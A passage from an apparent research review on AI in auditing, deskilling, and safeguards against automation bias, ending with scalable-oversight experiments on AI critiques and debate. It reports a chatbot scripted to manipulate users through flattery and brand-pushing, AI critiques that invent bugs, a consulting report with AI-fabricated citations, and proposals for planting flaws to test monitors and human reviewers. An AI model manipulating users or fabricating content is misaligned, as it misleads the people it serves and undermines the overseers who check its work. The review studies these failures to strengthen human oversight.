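So the medical evidence gives little reason to think that experienced people lose a skill within months, but it can't rule out a loss over ten years. The findings on polyp detection also may not apply to auditing, because an endoscopist uses much the same skill whether the AI is on or off, while an auditor whose software matches all the invoices may stop reading them.

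### People who learn with an AI

People who haven't yet learned a skill may be at greater risk. In a 2026 experiment, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Those who had the assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterward, compared with 67 percent for the others. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that the participants with the lowest scores had delegated the work to the AI. Because the developers were randomly assigned, the assistant probably caused the difference between the two groups. The experiment doesn't show that delegating caused the lowest scores, because participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who delegated may have been weaker or less interested from the start.

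A larger trial with about a thousand high-school students found a similar result in mathematics. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students with a basic GPT-4 tutor did 48 percent better on practice problems but 17 percent worse on a later exam without it. A version of the tutor designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. In another experiment, 95 undergraduates reviewed material on construction engineering. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that those who used an AI with a structured method for questioning it scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on an unaided test than those who had only lecture slides. Those who used the same AI without the method had a gain close to zero.

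These results suggest that a junior auditor could learn from an AI that asked her what was odd about the twelve invoices, but would learn little from one that told her. They also mean that her firm can't judge her progress from the work she does with AI, and that a partner who promotes the junior with the best working papers may be choosing the one who uses the software best. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found that people's performance with AI overstated how well they did later without it.

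Some of the decline after using AI comes from reduced effort. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 168 people answered reading-comprehension problems, about half of them with an AI that the researchers removed before the last three problems. On those three, people who had used the AI solved 76 percent and the others 89 percent. The AI users also skipped problems more often. A few minutes with an AI can't have damaged their reading, so the result is better evidence of reduced effort than of lost skill. But if this happened every working day, junior auditors would get less of the practice that builds skill.

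### Experiments planned on auditors' motivation

Auditors who let AI do their work might also become less motivated. Holmstrom and Peters proposed two experiments to test this idea in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?* The document contains their predictions and methods but no results, so it shows only what they expected.

The researchers start from self-determination theory, which holds that people are motivated from within when they feel in control of what they do, capable of doing it, and connected to others. An auditor who asks an AI to assess a loan makes fewer decisions, learns less from the work, and talks less to colleagues. They predict that this will make her less motivated, even in later tasks that involve no AI.

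In the first experiment, junior auditors would either assess a bank's loans themselves or watch a ChatGPT-style program do most of the assessment and record the outcome. Both groups would spend the same time on the same number of loans. They would then answer questions about their motivation and take a short test of whether they think past the obvious answer.

The second experiment would give more senior auditors the same loan task, then a second task, without AI, about another client's loan losses. Some of the second client's problems would be obvious from a single document, while others would require connecting several pieces of information, such as returns on one type of property and developments in one region. The researchers would record what each auditor opened and for how long. Before the second task, half of the auditors would rank reasons for enjoying their work, and the other half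 would rank something irrelevant. If AI does harm by reducing motivation, ranking reasons for enjoying work should most help the auditors who have just used AI.

Each experiment would involve about 120 auditors, and the second would divide them into four groups of 30. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, so the second experiment could easily miss a moderate effect. Peters's earlier study found no sign that relying on a tool made auditors less vigilant in later tasks, which is some reason to expect a small effect. Because each session would last less than an hour, any harm observed would be a temporary lapse. If ranking a few reasons restored the auditors' judgment, that would almost prove that they had lost no skill.

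### AI and restatements

Real audits seem to have improved where firms invested in AI. A company that discovers a serious error in its published accounts has to correct them, which is called a restatement. Researchers often use restatements to measure poor auditing, since an auditor approved the original accounts. Anastassia Fedyk and colleagues (2022) used more than 310,000 résumés to estimate how many AI specialists the 36 largest US audit firms employed. An increase of one standard deviation in a firm's recent AI investment was associated with a 5 percent lower likelihood of a restatement, 0.9 percent lower fees and, after four years, 7.1 percent fewer accounting employees.

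Kelvin Law and Michael Shen reached a similar conclusion about quality from over 400,000 auditor résumés. They inferred when each audit office adopted AI from when it hired people with skills such as machine learning. Clients of offices that adopted AI were less likely to need serious restatements. Auditors at these offices also judged more accurately whether clients had weak internal controls and whether clients were at risk of going out of business.

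The two studies disagree about jobs. Law and Shen found that offices with AI employed more auditors than other offices, especially at junior and middle levels, and they argue that AI let these offices take on more clients. Both results could be true if the offices with AI grew by winning clients from competitors while the firms as a whole shrank. The studies also disagree about fees. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?*, a summary of Law and Shen's findings, reports that fees did not change. Their result on jobs is mildly reassuring about skills, because an office that hires more juniors is still training people. But the job advertisements from these offices emphasized critical thinking, communication and client service, and nobody knows whether juniors can learn to doubt an invoice without first checking thousands of them.

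Neither study assigned AI to firms at random, and an office that hires machine-learning specialists may also be richer, better managed or choosier about its clients. Both studies also infer AI use from hiring, so they can't show which tools auditors used on a particular audit or whether anyone questioned the output.

### Errors that nobody finds

A restatement requires two things: the auditor missed an error, and somebody found it later. So

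restatements = accounts still misstated after the audit × chance that the error comes to light

Suppose, with invented numbers, that auditors examine 10,000 sets of accounts and that restatements then fall by 5 percent.

| | Accounts still misstated | Errors that come to light | Restatements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| Auditors catch more errors | 950 | 30% | 285 |
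| Auditors catch as many as before, but fewer of the rest come to light | 1,000 | 28.5% | 285 |
| Auditors catch fewer errors, and still fewer of the rest come to light | 1,140 | 25% | 285 |

A researcher who sees only the last column can't tell which of the three lower rows describes what happened. The chance of discovery could fall because next year's auditor, who might otherwise have caught this year's mistake, uses the same tool and misses it for the same reason. A bookkeeper who has learned which errors the tool misses would make those errors more common and harder to discover.

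A tool can also increase the number of restatements. If new software finds an error in last year's accounts, the company has to restate them, even though the audit has improved. A fall in restatements despite this effect would be stronger evidence of better audits than the formula suggests.

The most natural explanation of the two studies is still that AI helped auditors catch more errors of the kinds that usually come to light. The last row of the table requires the chance of discovery to fall by a sixth, which seems like a lot across all errors. A drop that large is more believable for one kind of fraud, and that kind could grow while the total fell. Law and Shen's result on clients at risk of going out of business is useful here because a company's collapse becomes public whether or not an auditor was looking for it.

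The auditors in these studies also mostly learned their work before AI. Like Bainbridge's operators, they may get good results from the tools partly because they still have the old skills. Better audits today therefore don't rule out a loss of skill that appears when these auditors retire.

*Human + AI in Accounting* (Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie, 2025) covers generative AI use among people who prepare accounts, based on a survey of 277 accountants and records from 79 small and medium-sized companies. Accountants who used AI supported 55 percent more clients a week and spent a smaller share of their time on data entry. AI use was also associated with closing the monthly books 7.5 days sooner and with ledgers 12 percent more detailed. A more detailed ledger gives an auditor more to check, but neither speed nor detail shows that the entries are right. Accountants chose whether to use AI, so the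 more capable ones may have adopted it first.

### What firms measure

Firms could learn more than outside researchers can, because they know which tools each team used. In June 2025 the FRC, the UK regulator, published a review of how the six largest UK audit firms approve automated tools. It found that the firms did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality, although they had some information about how often staff used them. Frequency of use is a poor measure of quality, because a tool that auditors open on every audit might help them catch errors or might give them an excuse not to look for errors themselves.

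The regulators' other work leaves the same gap. In July 2024 the PCAOB, the US regulator, reported that the largest firms used generative AI mainly for administration and research (Bramwell, 2024, *How Auditors Are Currently Using Generative AI*). That report described an early stage, before firms gave AI much of the audit itself. Accounting Today reports that the IAASB, which writes the international standards, held eight roundtables with more than 240 participants and then chose to issue non-authoritative guidance on new technology. Such guidance may help auditors apply the existing standards, but it can't require firms to measure anything.

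In a 2026 KPMG trial, more than 100 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, worked through every phase of the audit of a company in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized UK-listed companies. Daily Pioneer's *KPMG runs first end-to-end AI audit of UK-listed firm* reports that accountants carried out a conventional audit alongside them and that KPMG did not use the agents' work to approve the accounts. Having two audits of the same company in the same year gave KPMG an unusual chance to see what each one missed.

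KPMG's view that the AI asked some better questions than its accountants is encouraging, but KPMG built the system, and good questions don't necessarily uncover misstatements. Counting the errors that the agents found and the accountants missed, and vice versa, would be more informative. Even that count would cover only one company, which may have had few errors to find.

The agents also depended on experienced people. Kobie (2026) reports in *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme* that staff told the agents what to do, supplied data from earlier audits, checked their work and approved the results. Umesh (2026) reports in *KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company* that an auditor had to step in when an agent failed to match regulations with the company's documents. Somebody had to know the regulations well enough to see that the match was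 wrong. KPMG plans to extend the trial to as many as 20 larger audits, which could show whether people keep catching such failures once they become rare.

### A report that Deloitte partly refunded

In 2025 Deloitte, another of the four largest accounting firms, agreed to refund the Australian government part of its fee for a report. The report, which cost about A$440,000 (US$290,000), reviewed a computer system that penalizes people on welfare who miss their obligations. It cited academic works that did not exist and attributed an invented quotation to a court judgment. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors after publication. Deloitte then issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that its staff had used a generative AI model.

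Germer (2026), in *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself*, treats recent failures of this sort at large firms as a warning about AI in auditing. But the Australian report was consulting work, so it gave no opinion on a company's accounts and auditing standards did not apply. One case also can't show how often such errors get through, since reports without invented sources don't make the news.

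The case does show that an easily checked error can get through several levels of review at a large firm. Checking whether a book exists takes a minute and no special training, so the reviewers can hardly have lost the skill. They either didn't check or assumed that someone else had.

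## Safeguards that have been tested

Reviewers like Deloitte's may have the skill to catch an error but no pressing reason to look for it. Many safeguards are meant to give them one. A firm can ask a reviewer for her own answer before showing her the tool's, make her explain how she reached it, or let her see the tool fail. It can also assume she will miss errors and arrange for someone else to catch some of them.

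### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

ISA 520, the international standard on analytical procedures, requires an auditor who tests whether a figure is plausible to develop her own expectation of it and decide how large a difference she will accept without investigating. Suppose a haulage company employs 40 drivers at about £30,000 each. The auditor expects wages of about £1.2 million and will accept a difference of £50,000. If the books show £1.4 million, she must investigate the £200,000 difference. If she had looked at the books first, she might have thought of overtime and agency staff and found £1.4 million reasonable.

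A reviewer can record her own answer before looking at the AI tool's, and then make a final decision. The tool's answer can't anchor her first judgment, and a disagreement shows her what to look at again.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this method and two others that they call cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick thinking at the moment of decision. Their 199 online participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavor. A simulated AI misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

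| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with a forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting. Forcing did not improve results overall, and people may have rejected some good advice along with the bad. Judging from the figures, when the AI was right, people with a forcing design chose correctly about 67 percent of the time, compared with about 72 percent for people who saw the suggestion at once.

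In the original study, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex on a five-point scale (2.95 versus 2.64), but they were almost as willing to use them frequently (3.62 versus 3.78, a difference that was not significant). *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) later described the most effective designs more harshly, as often frustrating or cumbersome. A more serious problem is that the designs helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking got both the ingredient and its replacement right 11 percent of the time with forcing and 2 percent without. For everyone else, the figures were 6 and 3 percent, a difference that could be chance.

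A later experiment better isolates the effect of deciding before seeing the AI's advice. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) gave trainee teachers at a Chinese university 12 classroom scenarios with AI advice that was wrong half the time. In one, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The wrong advice was to call on pupils at random, because silence supposedly showed a lack of engagement. Participants had to choose a teaching plan and the reason for it, and Yan analyzed 218 people's answers.

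When the advice was wrong, trainees who had decided first chose the right plan and reason 53.5 percent of the time, compared with 37.3 percent for those who saw the advice first. Those who decided first did about as well as a group with no AI. When the advice was right, they scored 65.2 percent, compared with 66.2 percent for those who saw the advice first, a difference that could be due to chance. If that one-point loss is real, deciding first improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about 6 percent of the time. That threshold is rough, because the true loss could be zero or several points. Yan did not register the analysis plan in advance, and a panel of experts determined which answers counted as right.

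Deciding first can also make people stubborn. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from an AI's. The more confident people were in their own answer, the less often they switched, even after the researchers accounted for who was right. The analysis covered only 27 people, and the researchers had not planned it beforehand.

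Other attempts at forcing have failed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which forcing did not protect people from a biased AI when they made decisions about mental health emergencies. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) describes a trial, without AI, of an exercise meant to counter doctors' biases. The doctors believed it helped, but their diagnoses were no more accurate.

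In mental health emergencies, changing the form of the advice seems to work better. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose between sending medical help and calling the police. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the AI gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, their decisions remained unbiased. This fits the finding by Jain and colleagues that raters did better with an AI's evidence than with its verdict. In two experiments reported in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people relied less on wrong suggestions about routes or grammar when the AI explained them only partly and left the rest of the reasoning to the user.

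Nobody has shown that accountants use AI better when they decide first. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026) proposes that accountants record an estimate before they see an AI's output, but it does not test whether this improves their judgments. It also warns that a mandatory check can become a formality and that a mistaken first estimate can become an anchor. An auditor short of time could satisfy the rule by typing in last year's figure. If she follows it properly, she has to make a full judgment on every item, which takes up much of the time the tool was supposed to save. She also can't decide first about an invoice she never sees because triage filtered it out.

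### What reviewers have to answer for

Reviewers may check more carefully if they expect to have to explain their decisions. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in a flight simulation in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of automation bias than students held accountable for something narrower, such as how fast they responded. An audit senior who is accountable mainly for finishing on budget is closer to the students who were accountable for speed.

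It also matters whether the supervisor asks how the reviewer decided or only how things turned out. In a 1999 review of research on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that it makes people think more carefully only when they know before forming an opinion that they will have to explain it, they don't know what their audience wants to hear, and the audience cares more about the process than the outcome. Audits often fail these conditions because of the outcome effect and because a partner may let the team know which answer he prefers. An auditor who knows the partner's preference can prepare for questions by agreeing with it.

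In 2024, *Enhancing auditors' professional skepticism through nudges* reported a cheaper approach using nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option open. Auditors given the justification nudge were told that superiors and regulators scrutinize audits and that some auditors had recently been punished for missing aggressive accounting. They were also told to imagine answering personally for their opinion. Auditors given the social-norm nudge were told that auditors of their age perform very well and pay great attention to detail.

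One hundred young auditors in France read 14 pieces of evidence about a company, three of which pointed to aggressive accounting. They then rated the company's reporting from 1 (not aggressive) to 10 (very aggressive).

| What auditors read first | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Neither nudge | 6.43 |
| Social norm | 6.50 |
| Justification | 6.20 |
| Both | 7.19 |

Only the group with both nudges differed significantly from the group with neither. A higher rating may reflect better judgment or just more suspicion, so the researchers ran a second experiment that asked 20 auditors in Canada to pick out the aggressive items. The auditors found an average of 0.93 of the three without a nudge and 1.4 with one. Eye tracking showed that nudged auditors looked at the items more often and returned to them sooner. But all 20 did the task without a nudge first, so practice could explain the improvement.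 The score also left out sound items that auditors wrongly picked, so an auditor who picked everything would have scored three out of three. The nudges cost almost nothing, but neither experiment shows whether auditors still respond after reading the same message for a year.

Being watched can also make people reject good advice. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports that people concerned about how they looked to others followed an AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often, even though they knew the AI was 85 percent accurate. The answers they kept instead were right only about a quarter of the time, so their performance fell. A firm that asks auditors to justify agreeing with a tool but not overruling it may also lead them to reject good advice.

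### Warnings, and practice with a tool that fails

Telling people that a tool makes mistakes is the easiest safeguard, but it often does little by itself. Skitka's students knew that their aid could fail, and the raters in the Google DeepMind study saw two warnings, yet both groups followed wrong answers.

The wording and timing of a warning seem to matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute gave people in a medical task the same error rate, worded as either the AI's accuracy or its risk of error. Emphasizing the risk of error reduced the AI's influence more. Telling a reviewer that an AI is "wrong 15 percent of the time" may therefore protect them better than saying it is "85 percent accurate".

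*AI Watchdog* tested warnings that appear only when a chatbot seems to be manipulating the user. 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them, for example by flattering them or pushing a brand. A separate AI monitored the conversation. Some participants got a warning when it flagged possible manipulation, some got a briefing beforehand, and some got neither. Half the people in each of the first two groups also had to write a response.

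People followed the chatbot's manipulative recommendations 71.7 percent of the time with no warning and 53.7 percent of the time with a warning at the right moment. People who got the warning and also had to write a response, which was supposed to make them think harder, did not differ detectably from people with no warning. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The warning alone helped people resist manipulation but did not make them noticeably better at identifying it. By contrast, auditors who inherited a chart often saw the red flag but did not act on it.

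A timely warning requires a second system that can detect when the first is wrong. In this experiment, the monitor's output matched the script about 80 percent of the time. As with any triage, a reviewer who comes to depend on these warnings could miss any errors the monitor misses.

People may learn more from seeing a tool fail than from hearing that it can. In a 2008 experiment, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the information needed to verify a diagnosis. But the training did not reliably prevent them from accepting a false one, and the experiment may have been too small to detect a real benefit.

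An audit firm could copy this by adding a few wrong clearances to its training cases. The lesson might wear off after months in which the real tool makes no visible mistakes. Trainees will also learn most about the kind of failure they saw, so one who watched a tool misread foreign currencies may be no quicker to question its clearance of the consultancy's invoices.

### Planting errors for reviewers to find

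Airports continue such lessons during ordinary work through threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener then learns whether she caught it. The planted images make threats seem less rare and give her feedback she almost never gets from real threats. Airports also use them to score screeners. Under European Union rules, many airports retrain screeners who score below a minimum and require them to pass a test before they return to work.

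The experimental support comes mostly from work by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. They tried seven remedies for missing rare targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback increased detection. In the design that Chen and Howe (2016) describe in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, participants searched 1,000 images of luggage, 2 percent of which contained a target. When the researchers added ten blocks of 40 images, half of which contained a target, participants found the rare targets as reliably as common ones.

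They also raised more false alarms, because the bursts had made them more willing to report a target but no better at telling targets from other things. Later experiments with airport screeners and with specialists who examine cells for cervical cancer found improvements in both. A burst's effect lasts only a few dozen images, so a firm would have to keep repeating the bursts.

Feedback on planted errors can also make checkers too quick to report problems. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram task in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people too willing to report cancer. Another way to change the incentive is to reward rare finds more. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets, although rarity still affected detection more than reward did.

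Reviewing planted errors takes time that a firm could use for a second reviewer. Chen and Howe compared these two uses of time. In one condition, two people searched every image for a faint letter T, which appeared in 4 percent of images, and a third person settled disagreements. In the other, one person made the first search of each image and also searched many extra images. Each extra image contained a planted T and came with feedback, and together they raised the share of images with a T to 44 percent.

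Planting probably raised both hits and false alarms, with no clear gain in sensitivity. A second experiment with shapes more like tumors had much the same result. The researchers had hoped to justify a clinical trial but concluded they could not recommend one. Planting also took more time than double reading, even with an equal number of images. In the first experiment, people took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image had no target, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading.

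Reviewers may also learn to recognize planted test items. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 planted images from a European airport. They judged 34 percent unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects, and others lay where no terrorist would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65 percent of images with loose items in a tray but only 8 percent of those with a bag, so better placement could fix much of it.

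Screeners at that airport caught 88 percent of planted threats. The researchers think this probably overstates how many real threats they would catch, since an unrealistic image is usually easier to spot. A screener could earn a high score by looking for signs of bad editing. But screeners who do well on planted images also tend to do well on a certification test, so the scores remain useful for comparing screeners.

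Realistic errors are hard to plant in documents too. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test in which AI systems looked for 100 errors in research papers, ten in each. The first errors were so easy that the AI systems found them quickly. To make harder ones, the researchers had to delete information as well as insert mistakes. An audit firm might likewise remove the description of the work from a genuine consultancy invoice. It would have to track every altered document and restore the original before anyone relied on the altered version.

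*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that planted errors, even realistic ones, measure only how well reviewers find errors of the planted kinds. Their main advantage is that they can test automated and human checks together. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI developers plant flaws in the work of their AI systems and measure the share that both the automated monitors and the human reviewers miss. An audit firm could test its triage software and reviewers in the same way by planting faults before the software sorts the items. Faults planted only among the flagged items would not show how often the software fails to flag a fault.

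### Rechecking passed items at random

A firm can look for real errors in the same place by drawing a random sample of the items its tool passed. Suppose a reviewer rechecks n items and finds nothing wrong. If a share p of all passed items were faulty, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5 percent gives the highest error rate that the sample leaves plausible:

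(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

If a reviewer finds no errors in a sample of 300 passed items, they can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 percent of all passed items are faulty. For an error-free sample, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. If the reviewer finds one error, the limit rises to about 1.6 percent.

In the earlier example, the AI left 9,500 of 10,000 items unflagged, and 20 of those were faulty. A limit of 1 percent would still allow 95 faults. If the reviewer wants to find at least one of the 20, she needs a much larger sample. The chance that a sample of n items misses all 20 is approximately

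(1 − n / 9,500)²⁰

This falls to 5 percent when n is about 1,320.

| Items rechecked | Highest plausible error rate if none is faulty | Chance of drawing at least one of the 20 faults |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 12% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 47% |
| 1,320 | 0.2% | 95% |

At two minutes an item, rechecking 300 items takes 10 hours and rechecking 1,320 takes 44. Even the larger sample would contain fewer than three of the 20 faults on average, so rechecking removes few faults, but it is a good way to find out whether a tool is much worse than the firm believed. If the tool had missed 200 faults instead of 20, a sample of 300 would almost certainly include at least one.

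These figures assume that the reviewer recognizes every fault in her sample. If she recognizes only 75 percent of them, a clean sample of 300 puts an upper bound of about 1.3 percent on the error rate, and she needs about 1,760 items for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 20. She may do worse if she knows that the tool has already passed everything in front of her, so a firm could mix the rechecks with flagged items and remove the labels.

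Random rechecks are also weak against a fault that is visible only as a pattern. Suppose the software passes 11,850 of the 12,000 supplier invoices, including the consultancy's twelve. A single bill for £9,900 looks ordinary, so the reviewer would need to see at least two to notice a pattern. A random sample of 300 has a 26 percent chance of including at least one of the twelve but only about a 4 percent chance of including two or more. The firm would do better to choose suppliers at random and have the reviewer read all of each supplier's invoices together.

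The sample must be unpredictable, or a dishonest bookkeeper could avoid it. If a firm knows that some groups are riskier, such as invoices in foreign currencies, it can sample more from them. Even a small ongoing sample can help the firm notice when the tool gets much worse.

### A second reviewer and an outside inspector

A firm can have a second person review everything the first one reviewed, instead of only a sample. This catches fewer extra faults than it might seem if two people tend to miss the same ones, as a person and a tool do. Chen and Howe report that in Wolfe's experiments, two people searching the same images found no more targets than the better of the two did alone.

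Ordinary audit review is even less independent, because the reviewer starts from the preparer's conclusion. To get an independent opinion, the firm would have to give her the evidence without that conclusion, so that she decides before seeing her colleague's answer, just as a person can decide before seeing the machine's. This roughly doubles the work. If both people read only the same 500 flagged items, neither will see the 20 faults that triage failed to flag.

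A second AI is cheaper, but it helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, different models caught surprisingly different errors, so pooling their findings worked well. But in the study of evidence extraction from papers on microbes and cancer, four models tended to leave out the same things. A firm would have to test a pair of models on its own work to know which result applies.

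The best evidence for using AI as a second opinion comes from the ScreenTrustCAD trial in breast screening. The two radiologists read the mammograms without seeing the AI's result, so their judgment stayed independent of it.

Inspectors from outside the firm have less reason to protect the budget or the client. The PCAOB and the FRC choose completed audits, read the files and criticize work that falls short. In a 2016 study of foreign auditors of US-listed companies, Phillip Lamoreaux compared those in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections with those in countries that did not. Auditors subject to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. The two groups of countries may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that the prospect of inspection makes auditors more willing to object.

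Inspection comes too late to correct most of the audits it covers, and inspectors see mainly what the audit team wrote down. They can criticize a weak explanation in the file, but an invoice that the triage software wrongly passed may not be in the file. To catch that error, they would have to ask how the firm tested the software and what the firm's own rechecks found.

### How the safeguards compare

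Only three of these arrangements have evidence from working practice that detection stayed steady or improved. The evidence on inspection concerns auditors in general, not their use of AI.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Evidence from practice | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI sorts the items, but people still read all of them | Missing what the tool did not flag | Strong: a randomized trial with almost 106,000 women | People must keep reading low-risk items |
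| AI as an extra reader whose result stays hidden at first | Being swayed by the tool; missing what people overlook | Good: a large screening trial | No human reading saved, and more cases to discuss |
| Outside inspection | Failing to object or to do enough work | Moderate: a comparison of real audits, without random assignment | Inspectors' and firms' time; comes after the audit |

Experiments support the other safeguards, except for random rechecks, which are supported by arithmetic. Airports use planted threats every day, but the resulting scores measure how many planted threats screeners catch, not how many real ones.

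| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding first and other forcing designs | Accepting wrong answers | Moderate, with some failures; none with auditors | Time; holding on to a wrong first answer |
| Showing evidence or a flag without a verdict | Being swayed by the tool's conclusion | Moderate; quotations gave practiced raters no measurable gain | More reading |
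| Partial or easily checked explanations | Accepting wrong answers | Moderate, on simple tasks | Suits only work that people can verify |
| Arguments for both answers | Accepting a wrong verdict | Mixed | Two cases to weigh instead of one |
| Counterarguing | Doubting a tool too little | One audit experiment | May lead auditors to dismiss correct warnings |
| More detail about an AI's evidence | Discounting a machine's advice | One audit experiment | May make wrong advice persuasive |
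| Self-affirmation | Discounting advice that relies on AI | Two audit experiments | May increase acceptance of wrong advice |
| Accountability for accuracy | Not searching for oneself | Moderate, with students | Rejecting good advice to look independent |
| Justification and social-norm nudges | Overlooking signs of aggressive accounting | Weak: two small experiments | Almost none; may wear off |
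| Higher pay for accuracy | Accepting wrong answers | Mixed | Money |
| General warnings | Accepting wrong answers | Mixed; wording matters | Almost none |
| Warnings at the moment of a suspected error | Accepting wrong advice | One experiment | Needs a second system to detect errors |
| Practice with a tool that fails | Checking too little | Weak: one experiment with 24 people | Training time; may not cover new failures |
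| Varying how much the tool detects | No longer watching a predictable tool | Moderate, in flight simulations | More work for the person at times |
| Planted errors | Missing rare faults | Moderate, including with professionals | Extra items, false alarms, recognizable plants |
| Random rechecks | Not knowing what the tool missed | Sound arithmetic, no experiment | Large samples when faults are rare |
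| Independent second review | One person's oversights | Weak when both find the same faults hard | About twice the reading |
| A memo on how a colleague built a chart | Not acting on a red flag | One audit experiment; more reports, no clear rise in testing | Writing and reading the memo |
| Consistent rewards for justified checks | Not acting on a red flag | Moderate; fails when the tool raises too many false alarms | Supervisors must reward checks that find nothing |
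| Fewer false alarms | Ignoring a tool's warnings | One audit experiment | The tool usually misses more |
| AI that gives hints, not answers | Failing to learn the work | Moderate, with students | Slower work during training |

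## Experiments on people supervising AI models

Most of the evidence on these safeguards comes from studies of auditors, doctors and baggage screeners. Researchers in scalable oversight have tested a few of the safeguards, such as showing arguments for both answers, on people who judge an AI's work. These people usually know less about the subject than the AI, and the AI is usually right, so they struggle to be more accurate than they would be by accepting every answer.

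### Conversation, critiques and debate

In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues had participants answer hard multiple-choice questions, some on factual knowledge and some on long texts, while chatting with a language model. The participants did better than the model alone and better than people without it. The researchers suggested that participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

Two teams at OpenAI trained models to write critiques for human reviewers. William Saunders and colleagues described the idea in 2022, and Nat McAleese and colleagues applied it to computer code in 2024. The critiques pointed out more bugs, but some did not exist. A programmer can often run the code to see whether a reported bug is real, so an invented one mainly wastes her time. A reviewer who can't test a criticism is in a worse position, because she has only the outputs of two models to go on.

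In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a method in which two copies of an AI argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. It can work only if true arguments tend to persuade people more than false ones do. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for its assigned answer, whether it is right or wrong.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier results on debate as mixed. Short debates did not help judges with questions about long texts. Debate did better than consultancy when the debaters had read a text that the judge could not see. When the debaters had no such advantage, judges who used debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered the question on their own.

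In the researchers' experiments, each person judged one debate about a little-known development in science or technology. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. The researchers had about half of the judges start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy did not improve it. When several people judged the same debate and the researchers weighted their votes, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

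The debates clearly corrected some people, but 57.6 percent accuracy is not far above the 50 percent that guessing would give. GPT-5.2, one of the AI judges in the study, was right 84.9 percent of the time before it read any debate, so anyone who just wanted the right answer would have done better to ask it. Defenders of debate can fairly reply that the method is meant for cases in which nobody can trust the model's own answer. For those cases, the experiment shows that debate is better than nothing but doesn't show that it is good enough to rely on.

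People did better in an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that human judges with mainstream or skeptical beliefs reached 70.1 percent accuracy with AI debate. AI judges that imitated such people reached 78.5 percent.

### Answering what you know

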